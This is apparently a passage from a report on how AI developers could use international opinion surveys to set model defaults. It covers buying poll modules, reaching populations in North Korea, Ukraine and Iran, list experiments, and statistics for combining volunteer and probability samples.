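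Lloyd's Register Foundation gets only 10 minutes of Gallup's interview for its World Risk Poll. Gallup asks more than 100 questions a year in interviews of about an hour, so 10 minutes is probably enough for fewer than 20 simple questions. By comparison, OpenAI's participants together judged almost 1,000 different prompts. A developer would therefore have to use a survey module for a few general principles and test individual cases elsewhere.

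The wording also has to keep its meaning in translation. For Cookpad's module, the recipe company and Gallup started with an English text. Translators turned this into master versions in French, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian and Arabic. Local translators then translated from those, so a Kyrgyz respondent heard a translation of a Russian translation. Independent translators checked each version, but a phrase such as "the AI should decline" could still easily change meaning.

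Short questions can still capture some of the detail that matters for a model's behaviour. *Supplementary material. Gallup 60C 2020 Questions and operationalization* (2024) describes an academic module on child protection that randomly gave each respondent one of four versions of a statement. One version said the government should remove a child whose well-being was severely compromised by the parents' behaviour. Another gave the parents' poverty as the cause, and a third proposed help for the family instead of removal. Because the versions were assigned at random, a difference in agreement between them shows the effect of the changed words.

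A developer could do the same with a request to a chatbot. Every respondent might hear that a user asks how much of a painkiller is dangerous, but some would be told that the user is a nurse, and others that the user sounds upset. An interviewer can read such a description aloud in a few seconds, so respondents would not have to read and compare long answers. With 1,000 interviews and four versions, each version has 250 respondents, and the margin of error on the difference between two versions is about 9 percentage points before any design effect. That is too wide to measure subtle differences within a country. Pooled across 60 countries with 1,000 interviews each, the margin would be about 1 point.

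### What the programs have asked about AI

Gallup, in partnership with Microsoft, is asking about AI in its 2026 World Poll, as Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) lists five subjects: whether people are aware of AI, how often they use it, how they feel about it, what effect they expect it to have and whether they trust it. By September, Gallup had published results for 37 of a planned 140 countries. A median of 81 per cent of people knew of AI tools, and a median of 43 per cent used them daily.

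More people felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries, as Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*. The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and the Palestinian territories. People who used AI more often generally trusted it more, but Gallup cannot tell whether use leads to trust or the reverse.

In the same month, Pew Research Center published its own results from 37 countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) also reports growing awareness of AI, and growing concern in some places. Pessimism about jobs was more common in high-income countries than in middle-income ones, according to *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026). Pew also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI. In Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, among other places,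 people trusted China more than the United States or the European Union, according to *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026).

Pew's 2025 survey is more useful for designing questions, because it shows what happens when interviewers ask people about something they have never heard of. Pew Research Center first described AI in one sentence, as technology that learns tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures, and asked how much people had heard about it. The next question was whether its growing use in daily life made them feel more excited or more concerned:

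| Country | Had heard nothing about AI | Gave no answer on excitement or concern |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 49% | 10% |
| Indonesia | 43% | 5% |
| India | 35% | 26% |
| South Africa | 34% | 10% |
| Nigeria | 32% | 20% |
| Brazil | 30% | 5% |

At least 39 per cent of Kenyans had heard nothing about AI but still gave an opinion, even assuming that everyone who gave no answer had heard nothing about it either. They may have been reacting to the one-sentence description, or to new technology in general. Their answers still have some value, since people can have sound views on a machine that affects them without having followed the news. But a developer should report these answers separately and describe the situation in the question itself, as the child protection module did. Anthropic's 2023 trial excluded such people, which made its data cleaner but left out their views.

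In the same survey, Pew Research Center also found that people who used the internet almost constantly were more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI, and in every country they were more likely to have heard a lot about it. A developer that recruits online will therefore probably find more enthusiasm than exists in the whole population.

Pew's 2025 questions on AI covered how much people had heard about it, how they felt about it and whom they trusted to regulate it. None was about how a model should behave. Gallup's trust question, which is about whether AI provides accurate information, comes closest. Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist in charge of the analysis, told Gault that trust can also involve safety, fairness, privacy and whether AI serves people's interests, which the question does not cover. Even a complete measure of trust would not show whether people think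 a model should discuss suicide with a distressed teenager or write an advertisement for a politician. Afrobarometer has not listed AI among the new topics for Round 11.

### Who can buy questions, and on what terms

Microsoft's partnership settles whether Gallup will work with an AI company. Gallup's competitors do too. Ipsos (2025) surveyed about 21,000 adults in 21 countries about AI for Google in three weeks in 2024, though it interviewed them online. The other programs offer less direct routes:

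| Program | How a developer could get its questions asked | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup World Poll | Pay for a module | About 10 minutes at most, if the World Risk Poll is typical |
| World Values Survey | Run and pay for a country's survey, with up to 40 questions of its own | One country at a time, in a wave that takes years |
| Pew Research Center | Suggest a subject | Pew chooses its own questions and has its own funding |
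| Afrobarometer | Offer a grant | Staff write the questionnaire, and Round 11 has begun |

The World Values Survey's route is open to private companies, and 40 questions is at least twice as many as would probably fit into a Gallup module. A developer with money for only one or two large countries might learn more this way, if the Association accepted both the developer and its questions.

Timing is a problem with all of them. Gallup has to settle and translate its questions before interviews begin, so if a new model behaviour causes trouble in the summer, a developer may have to wait for next year's poll. By contrast, OpenAI published two editions of its Model Spec within eight months in 2025. A module is therefore better suited to questions that will outlast a particular model, such as whether an AI should ever contact someone else when a user seems to be in danger.

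The contract should also provide for each person's answers to be delivered alongside their age, education and internet access. National percentages alone would not show a developer whether people who are offline want something different. The contract should require response rates too. Lloyd's Register Foundation published them by region for 2025, but Gallup does not publish World Poll response rates for individual countries, according to its document for Cookpad.

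The remaining difficulty is credibility. Gallup's *Comprehensive Global Research That Drives Strategic Leadership*, a page for prospective clients, advertises custom research that "makes our partners famous" and offers to use the company's reputation to promote it. This could make readers suspect that the sponsor chose questions likely to produce flattering answers. A developer can reduce that suspicion by publishing the full questionnaire before the interviews start and every result afterwards, including the ones it decides not to follow.

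## Countries and people that ordinary surveys cannot reach

Buying questions on a running poll doesn't help where the poll cannot go, or where people cannot safely say what they think. Four obstacles cause most of these gaps:

- **No permission.** North Korea's government does not allow independent opinion surveys.
- **No safe access.** Ukrainian interviewers cannot work in the parts of Ukraine that Russia occupies.
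- **No usable frame.** The Democratic Republic of the Congo last completed a census in 1984, so a survey team has no reliable count from which to select areas.
- **No freedom to answer candidly.** Iranians do answer pollsters, but criticising the Islamic Republic to a stranger can be dangerous.

The first three leave data visibly missing. The fourth is harder to notice because it produces a complete dataset that may be wrong.

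### Surveying North Koreans outside North Korea

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, commissioned a survey of 36 people inside North Korea. The respondents came from eight provinces, but the interviewers probably knew them already, according to CSIS's *The Merits of Conducting Surveys Inside North Korea*. Knowing the interviewer made it safer to speak freely, but people who share an acquaintance may also share opinions. Even a random sample of 36 would have a margin of error of 16 percentage points.

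Most researchers instead interview North Korean refugees in South Korea, who numbered nearly 30,000 when CSIS published its commentary. More than 70 per cent were women, and 76 per cent came from two provinces on the Chinese border that have about 13 per cent of North Korea's population. Weighting can correct both imbalances, but it makes the estimates less precise. A refugee from any other province would have to count about 21 times as much as one from the two border provinces. The province weights alone give a design effect of 3.2, so a thousand interviews would be about as precise as a simple random sample of 316.

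Weighting a sample of refugees cannot correct for their decision to leave or for what they learn afterwards. CSIS cites surveys of North Korean refugees by Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland, in which about 2 per cent of those in China said they had left mainly for political freedom, compared with 27 per cent of those in South Korea. CSIS attributes the gap to growing political awareness after escape, but people with political motives may also be more likely to travel on to Seoul. Either explanation makes refugees a poor guide to opinion in North Korea.

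Refugees' knowledge of the North is also getting out of date. Only 38 North Koreans resettled in the South in the first quarter of 2025, and recent arrivals had mostly left home before the pandemic, according to KEI's *North Korean Refugees Are Increasingly Finding Success in South Korea*. Refugees are more reliable on what they experienced than on what their former neighbours now think. The 36 people inside the country described private markets and the collapse of state rationing much as refugees did, which is some reassurance that refugees' accounts of their experiences are reliable.

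### Telephones in war zones

Telephone surveys often continue where home visits are too dangerous. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, a Ukrainian polling organisation, calls randomly generated mobile numbers. People keep their numbers when they move, so somebody who fled from Kharkiv to Lviv stays in the sampling frame. With a census-based sample, an interviewer would go to the empty flat in Kharkiv. Displacement on a similar scale ruined Afrobarometer's sample in Burkina Faso.

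The institute's wartime samples leave out occupied territory and people who went abroad after the 2022 invasion. About 6 million Ukrainians, roughly 15 per cent of the pre-invasion population, are refugees abroad. If they differed from those who stayed by 10 points on some question, leaving them out would shift the figure for the pre-invasion population by 1.5 points. Leaving out the occupied areas may matter more, since opinion there could differ by much more than 10 points and nobody can safely measure it. The sample of those who remain could also be skewed, because men avoiding conscription may not answer calls from strangers.

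A government can also prevent surveys by cutting off communications. Kurzman (2026), in *What We Still Don't Know About Iran, and Why It Matters*, describes the American and Israeli war with Iran that began in February. For more than two months, most Iranians had almost no internet access and could not receive calls from abroad. Kurzman guessed that Iranians were divided over the war, but added, "I don't know, and neither does anyone else."

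An online survey in June, after the internet had returned, suggested that the guess was right. Of those surveyed, 42 per cent called the attack military aggression and nearly as many disagreed. In this case, waiting a few months was enough to get some evidence.

### Population grids made from satellite images

Where a country's census is old, a survey team can draw its sample from a gridded population map. The map divides the country into small squares, often about 100 metres across, and estimates how many people live in each. The team then selects squares the same way it would select census areas and sends interviewers there.

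Researchers build these grids in two ways. For a top-down grid, they take the last census total for a district and spread it over the squares where satellite images show buildings, so any error in the total carries over into the grid. For a bottom-up grid, they start with new counts in a sample of small areas and use the buildings in satellite images to predict the population everywhere else. Boo and colleagues (2022) did this for five Congolese provinces in *High-resolution population estimation using household survey data and building footprints*. When they tested the model on areas not used to fit it, it explained 79 per cent of the variation in population.

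Top-down grids seem to do much worse in the countryside. Láng-Ritter and colleagues (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, compared five widely used grids with counts of the people displaced by 307 dam projects in 35 countries. The grids undercounted these residents by 53 to 84 per cent. The typical undercount could be smaller, because river valleys chosen for dams are unusual places and resettlement records also contain errors.

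Suppose a country has 6 million rural and 4 million urban residents, and its population grid misses half the rural ones. The countryside then appears to have 43 per cent of the population instead of 60, and gets too few interviews. If rural and urban people differed by 20 points on a question, the national figure would be off by 3.4 points. That error is tolerable for many purposes and much smaller than the error from leaving the countryside out.

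Satellite images show where buildings are, but household surveys and censuses are still needed to find out how many people live in them. That work has lost much of its funding. In early 2025, the Trump administration ended American support for the Demographic and Health Surveys, which had run household surveys in about 90 countries, and for the United Nations Population Fund, which helps governments hold censuses. The Gates Foundation later paid to keep some of the household surveys going. Population grids will look up to date because they use new satellite images, even when the household sizes used to make them are ten years old. Opinion surveys also use these surveys and censuses to weight their samples by education and household size, so the cuts also affect countries where interviewers can travel freely.

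### Anonymous surveys in Iran

The Group for Analyzing and Measuring Attitudes in Iran (GAMAAN), a foundation registered in the Netherlands, argues that face-to-face and telephone surveys cannot give valid results in Iran, because people hide or change their views when they fear the authorities. It therefore recruits people anonymously online, mainly through Psiphon, a tool for getting around internet censorship.

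*Iranians’ Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War* (Maleki, 2026) describes GAMAAN's survey of June 2026. Psiphon, which helps people get around internet censorship, and two similar tools showed users an invitation, and 31,450 people in Iran gave usable answers within a week. About 97 per cent of them came through Psiphon. The target population was literate residents aged 15 or over, who make up about 90 per cent of that age group.

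The raw sample looked very different from this population:

| Group | Share of respondents | Share of target population |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 22.8% | 47.8% |
| Aged 15 to 29 | 8.1% | 28.4% |
| Rural residents | 4.8% | 20.3% |
| University-educated | 67.9% | 25.6% |

GAMAAN corrected it by raking, which adjusts the weights to match the population on one characteristic at a time, repeating the cycle until all of them match. The characteristics were age, sex, education, province and urban or rural residence. On average, a respondent without a degree counted about six times as much as a graduate. The weights cut the effective sample size to 6,211, a design effect of about 5. Chance alone would give a margin of error of 1.2 points, but Maleki reports a more cautious 3 points.

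The weighted sample came close to official figures on characteristics GAMAAN had not used in the weights. Weighting lowered measured employment from 50.8 per cent to 36.2 per cent, against an official 36.6 per cent. The match was weaker on language. About 70 per cent of the weighted sample spoke Farsi at home, compared with 60 per cent in the reference figures, so linguistic minorities were still under-represented.

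These checks do not show whether people who use Psiphon and accept an invitation think like other Iranians of the same age and education. The invitation reached only people using one of the three tools that week, and they chose whether to respond, although Maleki calls the recruitment similar to random sampling. Between 3 and 5 million people in Iran use Psiphon on a given day, well under a tenth of the target population. *VPN sampling*, an account of the method, argues that weighting can greatly reduce sampling errors, but that nothing can effectively remove errors caused by fear. However, GAMAAN's weights do not include religion or politics, on which Psiphon users may well differ from other Iranians.

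### Who is right about religion?

GAMAAN repeated four questions from the World Values Survey, which interviewed Iranians face to face in 2020. The two surveys roughly agreed on how many people found family, friends and work very important. On religion they were far apart:

| Importance of religion | World Values Survey, 2020 | GAMAAN, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very important | 69.4% | 22.2% |
| Not at all important | 4.2% | 42.9% |

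Maleki points out that the two surveys differ only on the sensitive question, which suggests that people were afraid to tell an interviewer the truth. But the same pattern would appear if GAMAAN's respondents were less religious than other Iranians, since secular people value their families and jobs too. Between the two surveys, Iran also went through two waves of mass protest and a war.

If everyone in both surveys was honest and nobody's views had changed, GAMAAN's respondents could represent no more than a tenth of the population, because 42.9 per cent of a tenth is already 4.3 per cent. But by Maleki's figures, about 71 per cent of Iranians use some tool to avoid censorship. Selection would therefore have to be extremely strong to explain the whole gap, and fear or a real change in opinion seems likely to explain part of it.

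Anonymity can distort answers as well. *Survey Zoroastrians* (2023) reports that in an earlier GAMAAN survey of 50,000 people, 8 per cent identified as followers of Zoroastrianism, Iran's main religion before Islam. Official counts record about 25,000 Zoroastrians, or 0.03 per cent of the population. Many of the respondents who chose this label were probably expressing admiration for pre-Islamic Iran, or contempt for the clergy, rather than describing their religious practice. A developer that took the 8 per cent literally would badly overestimate how many Iranians want a chatbot to know Zoroastrian rites.

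### The rival telephone surveys

The Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (CISSM) surveys Iranians by telephone instead. Its polling company dials random landline numbers in all 31 Iranian provinces, selects an adult at random in each household and calls back up to three times, according to CISSM's *Methodological Note to “Trump’s Regime Change Fantasies Never Stood a Chance”* (2026). One of these surveys had a response rate of 60 per cent (CISSM 2024), far above what Gallup gets by telephone in Europe. CISSM's sample is much better than GAMAAN's, but people may not be willing to criticise their government to a stranger who has called their home.

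CISSM has tested whether respondents were just reciting official lines. In each of three surveys in 2019, more than 94 per cent of them contradicted the government at least once, so they clearly were not. But a person can complain about one policy and still be too afraid to reject the whole system, so the test cannot rule out that fear shaped answers to the most dangerous questions.

In 2023, CISSM also drew a quarter of one sample from mobile numbers to see whether landline owners were more loyal, and found only two minor differences. This check would miss a moderate bias, because with about 250 mobile and 750 landline interviews, the margin of error on a difference between the two groups is 7 points. In a 2021 comparison, CISSM's and Gallup's results agreed within 4 points, but Gallup used similar telephone methods, so fear would have affected both.

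The two sides disagree most about the political system. *Do Iranians Overwhelmingly Oppose the Regime?* (Carl, 2026), an opinion piece that accuses GAMAAN of oversampling dissidents, reports that 80 per cent of CISSM's respondents in 2024 opposed replacing the Islamic Republic. In GAMAAN's survey two years later, 13 per cent chose the Islamic Republic as their preferred system. The questions were worded differently and there was a war between the two surveys, but neither can easily explain a gap this large.

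Other evidence from 2026 supports GAMAAN on the direction of opinion. *Iran's Public Mood Darkens Amid War and Unrest* (Vigers, 2026) reports that approval of Iran's leadership is the lowest Gallup has recorded. According to News Radio KOTA's *Leaked Iran report finds record public anger as regime focuses on holding power* (2026), a confidential report for Iran's president found that most people wanted either regime change or deep reform. Neither source establishes how many Iranians want to end the current system, since some of those who want "deep reform" could still want to keep it.

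### List experiments

A list experiment lets people express an opinion without revealing to the interviewer that they hold it. Researchers randomly assign half the respondents to hear three harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half do the same with a fourth, sensitive statement added, such as "I support the president".

If the first half agrees with 1.7 statements on average and the second half with 2.3, the extra 0.6 must come from the sensitive statement. That means about 60 per cent of people support the president. If 85 per cent say so when asked directly, 25 per cent appear to be hiding their view.

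This protection greatly reduces precision. If the counts have a standard deviation of 0.9 and each half has 500 people, the margin of error is about 11 points, compared with 3 for a direct question to all 1,000. Matching the direct question's precision would take about 13,000 interviews. The protection also fails for anyone who agrees with every statement or with none, because the total then reveals their answer.

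List experiments in China have found a lot of concealment. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states*, ran four in an online survey and estimated that support for the regime was 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points lower than direct answers indicated. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found that more than 90 per cent supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 per cent did in list experiments. They regard this range as an upper limit on support, because some people may not trust the list either.

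In Russia, the results are less clear. Frye and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's popularity real?*, estimated support for Putin in early 2015 at about 80 per cent, within 10 points of the figure from direct questioning. Chapkovski and Schaub (2022), in *Solid support or secret dissent?*, found a larger gap in an online experiment early in the full-scale war in Ukraine. When asked directly, 68 per cent of participants supported the war, compared with 53 per cent in the list experiment.

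Some of these gaps may come from the method itself. People tend to undercount when a list gets longer, even if none of the statements is sensitive. Frye and colleagues checked for this with placebo lists, whose extra statement nobody had reason to lie about, and found signs of a small downward bias. When they repeated their study some years later, support for Putin looked considerably lower than in direct questions, but the placebo lists suggested that undercounting might be responsible. They warned researchers against taking such estimates at face value.

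Careless answers also pull the result towards 50 per cent. People who pick a number at random will average 1.5 on a list of three items and 2 on a list of four, and the experiment counts that difference of 0.5 as 50 per cent support. If true support were 95 per cent and a fifth of respondents answered at random, the experiment would show 86 per cent, and 9 per cent of the population would seem to be hiding their real opinion. More than half the respondents would have to answer at random to lower the result from 95 per cent to 70. Carelessness alone therefore probably cannot explain the Chinese results. However, those samples came from the internet and may not represent older or rural people.

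List experiments also do nothing about people who refuse to take part, as Carl concedes about one in Iran. In that experiment, CISSM asked whether the system of government would change, and the list gave only a slightly higher figure than the direct question. But the question was about what people expected, and loyal citizens and dissidents alike could answer it either way.

### Estimates borrowed from similar people

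Statisticians can also estimate a group's opinion from the answers of similar people, usually by multilevel regression and poststratification. A model estimates the opinion of each type of person, such as rural women under 30 without a degree, relying more on similar types where there are few interviews. The researchers then average these estimates, weighting each type by its share of the population in the census.

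Statistical adjustment can work well with very skewed samples. In *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls*, Wang and colleagues (2015) surveyed Xbox users, 93 per cent of whom were men, and produced estimates of the 2012 American presidential race in line with those of leading poll analysts. But they could adjust for each person's party and previous vote because good American data exist on both, and nobody has comparable data for Iran.

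With no interviews in a country, the model can only predict from similar countries. Suppose the true figures for such countries differ from the model's predictions by a standard deviation of 10 points. The estimate for an unsurveyed country would have a margin of error of about 20 points, and adding 100 random interviews there would cut it to about 9. A developer with a small budget should therefore spend it on a few interviews before paying for a more elaborate model.

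### Simulated respondents

A language model can answer survey questions as an imagined resident of any country, including those where nobody can do interviews. Researchers can only test the accuracy of these answers by comparing them with real ones, so the evidence comes from countries that somebody has surveyed.

Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained models on results from two global surveys and tested them on countries and questions left out of the training. The trained models predicted national results much better than models that were only prompted, even for new countries. But even the best ones struggled, especially with new questions, and every question about how a chatbot should behave would be new to them.

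Boelaert and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias*, found that models' answers varied too little and were often wrong, in a direction that changed from topic to topic. This makes the errors harder to correct than if they always ran the same way. Pew's 2026 test, described earlier, found large errors even for the United States, which has far more published polling than most countries.

Newer models will probably predict better than the ones in the 2025 tests, but in a country like Iran it would be hard to check whether they do. A model asked how many Iranians consider religion unimportant could reproduce the World Values Survey's 4 per cent or GAMAAN's 43 per cent, since both are on the web, and a more capable model has no extra interviews to help it choose between them. Simulation is safer for testing a questionnaire, for example to find ambiguous statements.

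### When to leave the gap

These substitutes can still help a developer, provided it does not ask too much of them:

| Substitute | What it can support |
|---|---|
| Refugee surveys | Accounts of life in the country when the refugees left |
| Telephone surveys in war zones | Opinion among people with a working phone in the areas covered |
| Gridded frames | Ordinary probability samples, if somebody checks rural counts on the ground |
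| Anonymous online surveys | Evidence that a view exists and is common among connected people |
| List experiments | A rough test of whether direct answers hide dissent |
| Estimates from similar groups | Better figures for small groups that already have some interviews |
| Simulated respondents | Drafting and testing questions |

A developer can work out how much a gap in coverage matters before it tries to fill it. Suppose 60 per cent of the people it surveyed want a model to refuse some request, and the countries it could not survey have 3 per cent of the world's population. The world figure would be 58.2 per cent if everybody in those countries disagreed and 61.2 per cent if everybody agreed. A majority favours refusal either way, so the developer can publish the range. North Korea has about 0.3 per cent of the world's people, so leaving it out could hardly affect any global result.

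If the missing countries had 18 per cent of the population, roughly China's share, the range would be 49.2 to 67.2 per cent. The majority would no longer be certain, so a substitute would be worth its cost.

This works only for global figures. If a default applies in one country and there is no data from that country, any result is possible. Where two substitutes disagree, the developer should publish both. Averaging the two Iranian figures on religion would give 24 per cent, a number that neither survey supports.

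A developer should not survey people when answering would put them in serious danger. According to Kurzman, Iranians risked execution during the blackout for possessing a smuggled satellite phone. Learning their views on a chatbot's defaults would not have justified encouraging anyone to use one.

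## Which practices AI developers could adopt

The four survey programs have solved the same practical problems in different ways:

| Program | Who controls the design | Where respondents come from | How it treats gaps | Who pays | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | National teams, after central approval of the sample | The best list or map each team can find | Teams leave out regions or questions, and nobody surveys a country without a sponsor | Each team's own funders | Over 6 years for wave 7 |
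| Gallup World Poll | Gallup | Census areas or phone numbers, but volunteers in China | Gallup leaves out dangerous and remote areas and lists them | Subscribers and clients | 9 months for 140 countries and territories |
| Pew Research Center | Pew's staff | Phone numbers, census areas, address lists | Pew leaves out countries it cannot sample well | Mainly its parent organisation | 3 months for 37 countries |
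| Afrobarometer | Central staff, with local partners | Census areas | Partners replace a few areas, and the network leaves out a country if it cannot sample it properly | Grants | 21 months for 38 countries |

A developer can adopt individual practices from any of the survey programs. Some would cost almost nothing, while others make sense only for an organisation that runs surveys all the time.

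### Rules for the sample

Before recruiting anyone, a developer should write down which population its results will describe. Training feedback often lacks such a definition. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) calls the population behind general-purpose models "typically ill-defined", because developers draw on mixed and often undocumented groups. A definition is quick to write but harder to follow, since a company that names "all adults in India" must then reach people who are offline or admit that it did not. A company that waits until the results are in will be tempted to define the population as whoever answered.

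The company should also publish a coverage and exclusion report for each country, with the share of the target population that had no chance of selection, the places and languages left out, the response rate and the design effect. The fieldwork firm already has most of these figures, so the report should take a few days per country if the contract requires it from the start. Lyberg and colleagues warn that organizations running comparative surveys often disclose little about quality problems, which makes their estimates look more precise than they are. Readers can use the report to work out the highest and lowest possible support for a default in each country.

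Outside approval of sample designs is also worthwhile, but it is a weak check on its own. The World Values Survey's committee seems to have accepted designs that fell short of its own minimum. Reviewers therefore also need to check the finished data and have some control over payment. Afrobarometer has this control because it pays about half of a partner's fee only after it approves the sample. If three statisticians each spent a day on each of 40 designs and charged US$1,000 a day, the review would cost US$120,000, though the daily fee is a guess. The larger obstacle is probably that a company would have to let outsiders delay its survey.

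Contracts should set a minimum effective sample size, so that a fieldwork firm can't save money by concentrating its interviews in a few places. Suppose the minimum is 667, the effective size of a 1,000-interview sample with a design effect of 1.5. Pew's 2025 survey of Kenya had a design effect of 2.44, so the same precision there would take about 1,630 interviews. At Afrobarometer's data-collection cost of US$77 per interview, the extra 630 would add about US$48,000.

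This rule works only for probability samples, because the design effect leaves out bias. Yang and colleagues calculated a stricter effective sample size that includes bias, defined as the size of a simple random sample with the same total error. The median was 2 for the Facebook survey in India, which had about 25,000 responses a week, and 9 for the much smaller telephone survey. A developer should not accept an ordinary effective sample size as evidence that a panel of volunteers is accurate.

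### Partners, questions and shared costs

Finding good local partners is possible but slow. Afrobarometer's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* shows that 18 organisations applied to become its core partner for French-speaking Africa, and that the search ran from early 2024 to late 2025. A developer would have to run similar searches in dozens of countries and then give its partners enough work to keep their trained staff between surveys.

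A single developer should hire survey partners that other networks have already trained rather than train its own. In December 2025, Afrobarometer's Ugandan partner completed the interviews for a planned sample of 2,400 people in 18 days, with money it had raised from the Danish Embassy. Open bidding is still useful for choosing among such partners, as long as the lowest price does not automatically win.

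A fixed core of questions with rotating modules would suit AI value input well, and the core can be very short. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) measures food insecurity with eight questions in the Gallup World Poll. They take less than three minutes on average to ask face to face, according to the World Bank's *Indicator 2.1.2*, and the FAO has versions in more than 200 languages and dialects. A developer could ask eight questions about general principles every year and use the remaining time for questions about new problems.

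An AI developer that tracks answers to core questions over time could not reword one without breaking the trend, even after the developer's own rules had changed. It should therefore test the questions for a year before settling on their wording. Afrobarometer planned to test its Round 11 modules with focus groups in Ghana and Kenya, where participants would comment on how easy the questions were to understand.

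Every questionnaire should also ask whether the survey firm may contact the respondent again, because a developer cannot get that consent later. *Can remote survey methods yield representative samples in LMICs?* (Innovations for Poverty Action, 2024) describes how some projects during the pandemic telephoned people from national samples first recruited in person. If 75 per cent of 1,000 respondents agree to be contacted and 60 per cent of those answer the second time, the second sample has 450 people. At a design effect of 1.5, the margin of error rises from 3.8 to 5.7 percentage points, which is still good enough for a quick reading. The fieldwork firm should keep the phone numbers, since many people would object to an AI company holding their number alongside their political views.

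Developers could share the cost of a survey. The World Bank lists the Gates Foundation, the Mastercard Foundation and three of its own units as funders of the 2025 Findex. If four developers split the cost of a US$8 million survey equally, each would pay US$2 million and get the same data. None of them could quietly choose only flattering questions. A fifth developer could use the published data without paying, so contributors would need an extra benefit, perhaps a few questions of their own. Pooling is worth trying for the core questions, but it suits questions about one company's new product less well because that company may not want its competitors to see them.

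### How much bias a large sample can afford

A developer might still prefer 80,000 volunteers to 1,000 people selected at random, since volunteers are much cheaper to recruit. Root mean square error puts the two on the same scale by combining bias with chance:

root mean square error = √(bias² + variance).

For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly split, 1,000 interviews with a design effect of 1.5 give a variance of 1.5 × 50²/1,000 = 3.75 squared percentage points. If the sample has no bias, its error is √3.75, or 1.9 points. For 80,000 volunteers the variance is only 50²/80,000 = 0.03, but a bias of 5 points would make their error √(25 + 0.03), or 5.0 points. The volunteers have a smaller error only if their bias is below √(3.75 − 0.03), again about 1.9 points.

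Probability samples also have biases in practice. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared six American samples of about 5,000 people each with official figures on 28 subjects, including voting, health and work. The average error was 5.8 points for the three opt-in samples and 2.6 points for the three probability panels. Chance should account for less than 1 point in samples that large, so most of the 2.6 points must have come from something other than chance.

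The break-even bias for 80,000 volunteers therefore depends on both the size and the quality of the alternative:

| Probability interviews | Break-even bias if the probability sample is unbiased | Break-even bias if it is off by 2.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3.9 points | 4.7 points |
| 500 | 2.7 points | 3.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points | 3.2 points |
| 4,000 | 1.0 point | 2.8 points |

Even 250 random interviews would be more accurate than an opt-in sample with the average error that Pew found. Averaging across countries increases the advantage of probability samples, because chance errors largely cancel out. Over 40 equally weighted countries, a chance error of 1.9 points shrinks to 0.3, while a 5-point bias in the same direction everywhere remains 5 points.

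Opt-in samples can also be more accurate than probability panels. All three of Pew's probability panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while two of the opt-in samples came within 1 point and the other was 3 points too high. People who agree to join a panel seem to be unusually interested in politics. If they are also unusually interested in technology, a probability panel could be badly wrong about AI, so a developer should compare its respondents' use of AI with an outside figure where one exists.

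The American figures probably make opt-in samples elsewhere look better than they are. *Survey sampling in the Global South using Facebook advertisements* (Rosenzweig, Bergquist and colleagues, 2025) recruited 1,528 people in Kenya, 5,168 in Mexico and 3,277 in Indonesia. Weighting reduced the imbalances, but the samples were still generally more educated than the population, and the Kenyan one was too urban. Part of the problem was that people who had not finished secondary school were severely under-represented among Facebook users in all three countries. In Indonesia, a commercial online panel was even more skewed towards educated people and cost far more.

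### Adjusting a large sample with a small one

Statisticians have several ways to combine the two kinds of sample. One is to average the two results. Sen and Lahiri (2024), in *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys*, give an established formula in which the volunteers' result gets a weight of

*v*₁/(bias² + *v*₁ + *v*₂),

where *v*₁ is the variance of the probability sample's result and *v*₂ that of the volunteers' result. With the figures above, the weight is 3.75/(25 + 3.75 + 0.03), or 13 per cent. The combined error is 1.8 points instead of 1.9. About 150 more random interviews would have achieved the same, so the 80,000 volunteers add very little.

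Sen and Lahiri propose subtracting the bias from the volunteers' result before averaging. If the developer knew the bias exactly, the error would fall below 0.2 points. Estimating the bias as the gap between the developer's two samples doesn't help, because subtracting that gap from the volunteers' result gives the small sample's result. The developer would need an outside figure, and there usually isn't one for a new question about chatbots.

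A more promising approach uses what the two samples reveal about different kinds of people. Seaman, Nyberg and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly robust integration of nonprobability and probability survey data*, review estimators that work in three steps:

1. Among the volunteers, model how answers depend on characteristics that both surveys recorded, such as age and education.
2. Use that model to predict an answer for everyone in the probability sample, and take the weighted average.
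3. Add the average prediction error among the volunteers, giving more weight to the kinds of people who rarely volunteer.

The last step requires a second model, which predicts who volunteers. The method is called doubly robust because, in a large sample, the result is right if either model is right.

Suppose a quarter of a country's adults are graduates, and 60 per cent of graduates favour some default, compared with 40 per cent of everyone else. Support among all adults is then 45 per cent. If three quarters of the volunteers are graduates, their raw result is 55 per cent, and the adjustment brings it back to 45.

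Suppose half of the non-graduates are offline and only 30 per cent of those offline favour the default. True support is 41.25 per cent, but the adjusted result is still 45, because no offline person volunteered and the model treats offline non-graduates like those who are online. Seaman and colleagues assume that everyone has some chance of volunteering and that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who volunteer hold the same views as those who don't. If either assumption fails, both models can be wrong at once, and recruiting more volunteers won't correct the error.

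Some volunteers can make the combined estimate worse. Savitsky, Williams and colleagues found that leaving out volunteers with a low chance of appearing in either sample reduced the error (*Thresholding Nonprobability Units in Combined Data for Efficient Domain Estimation*, 2025).

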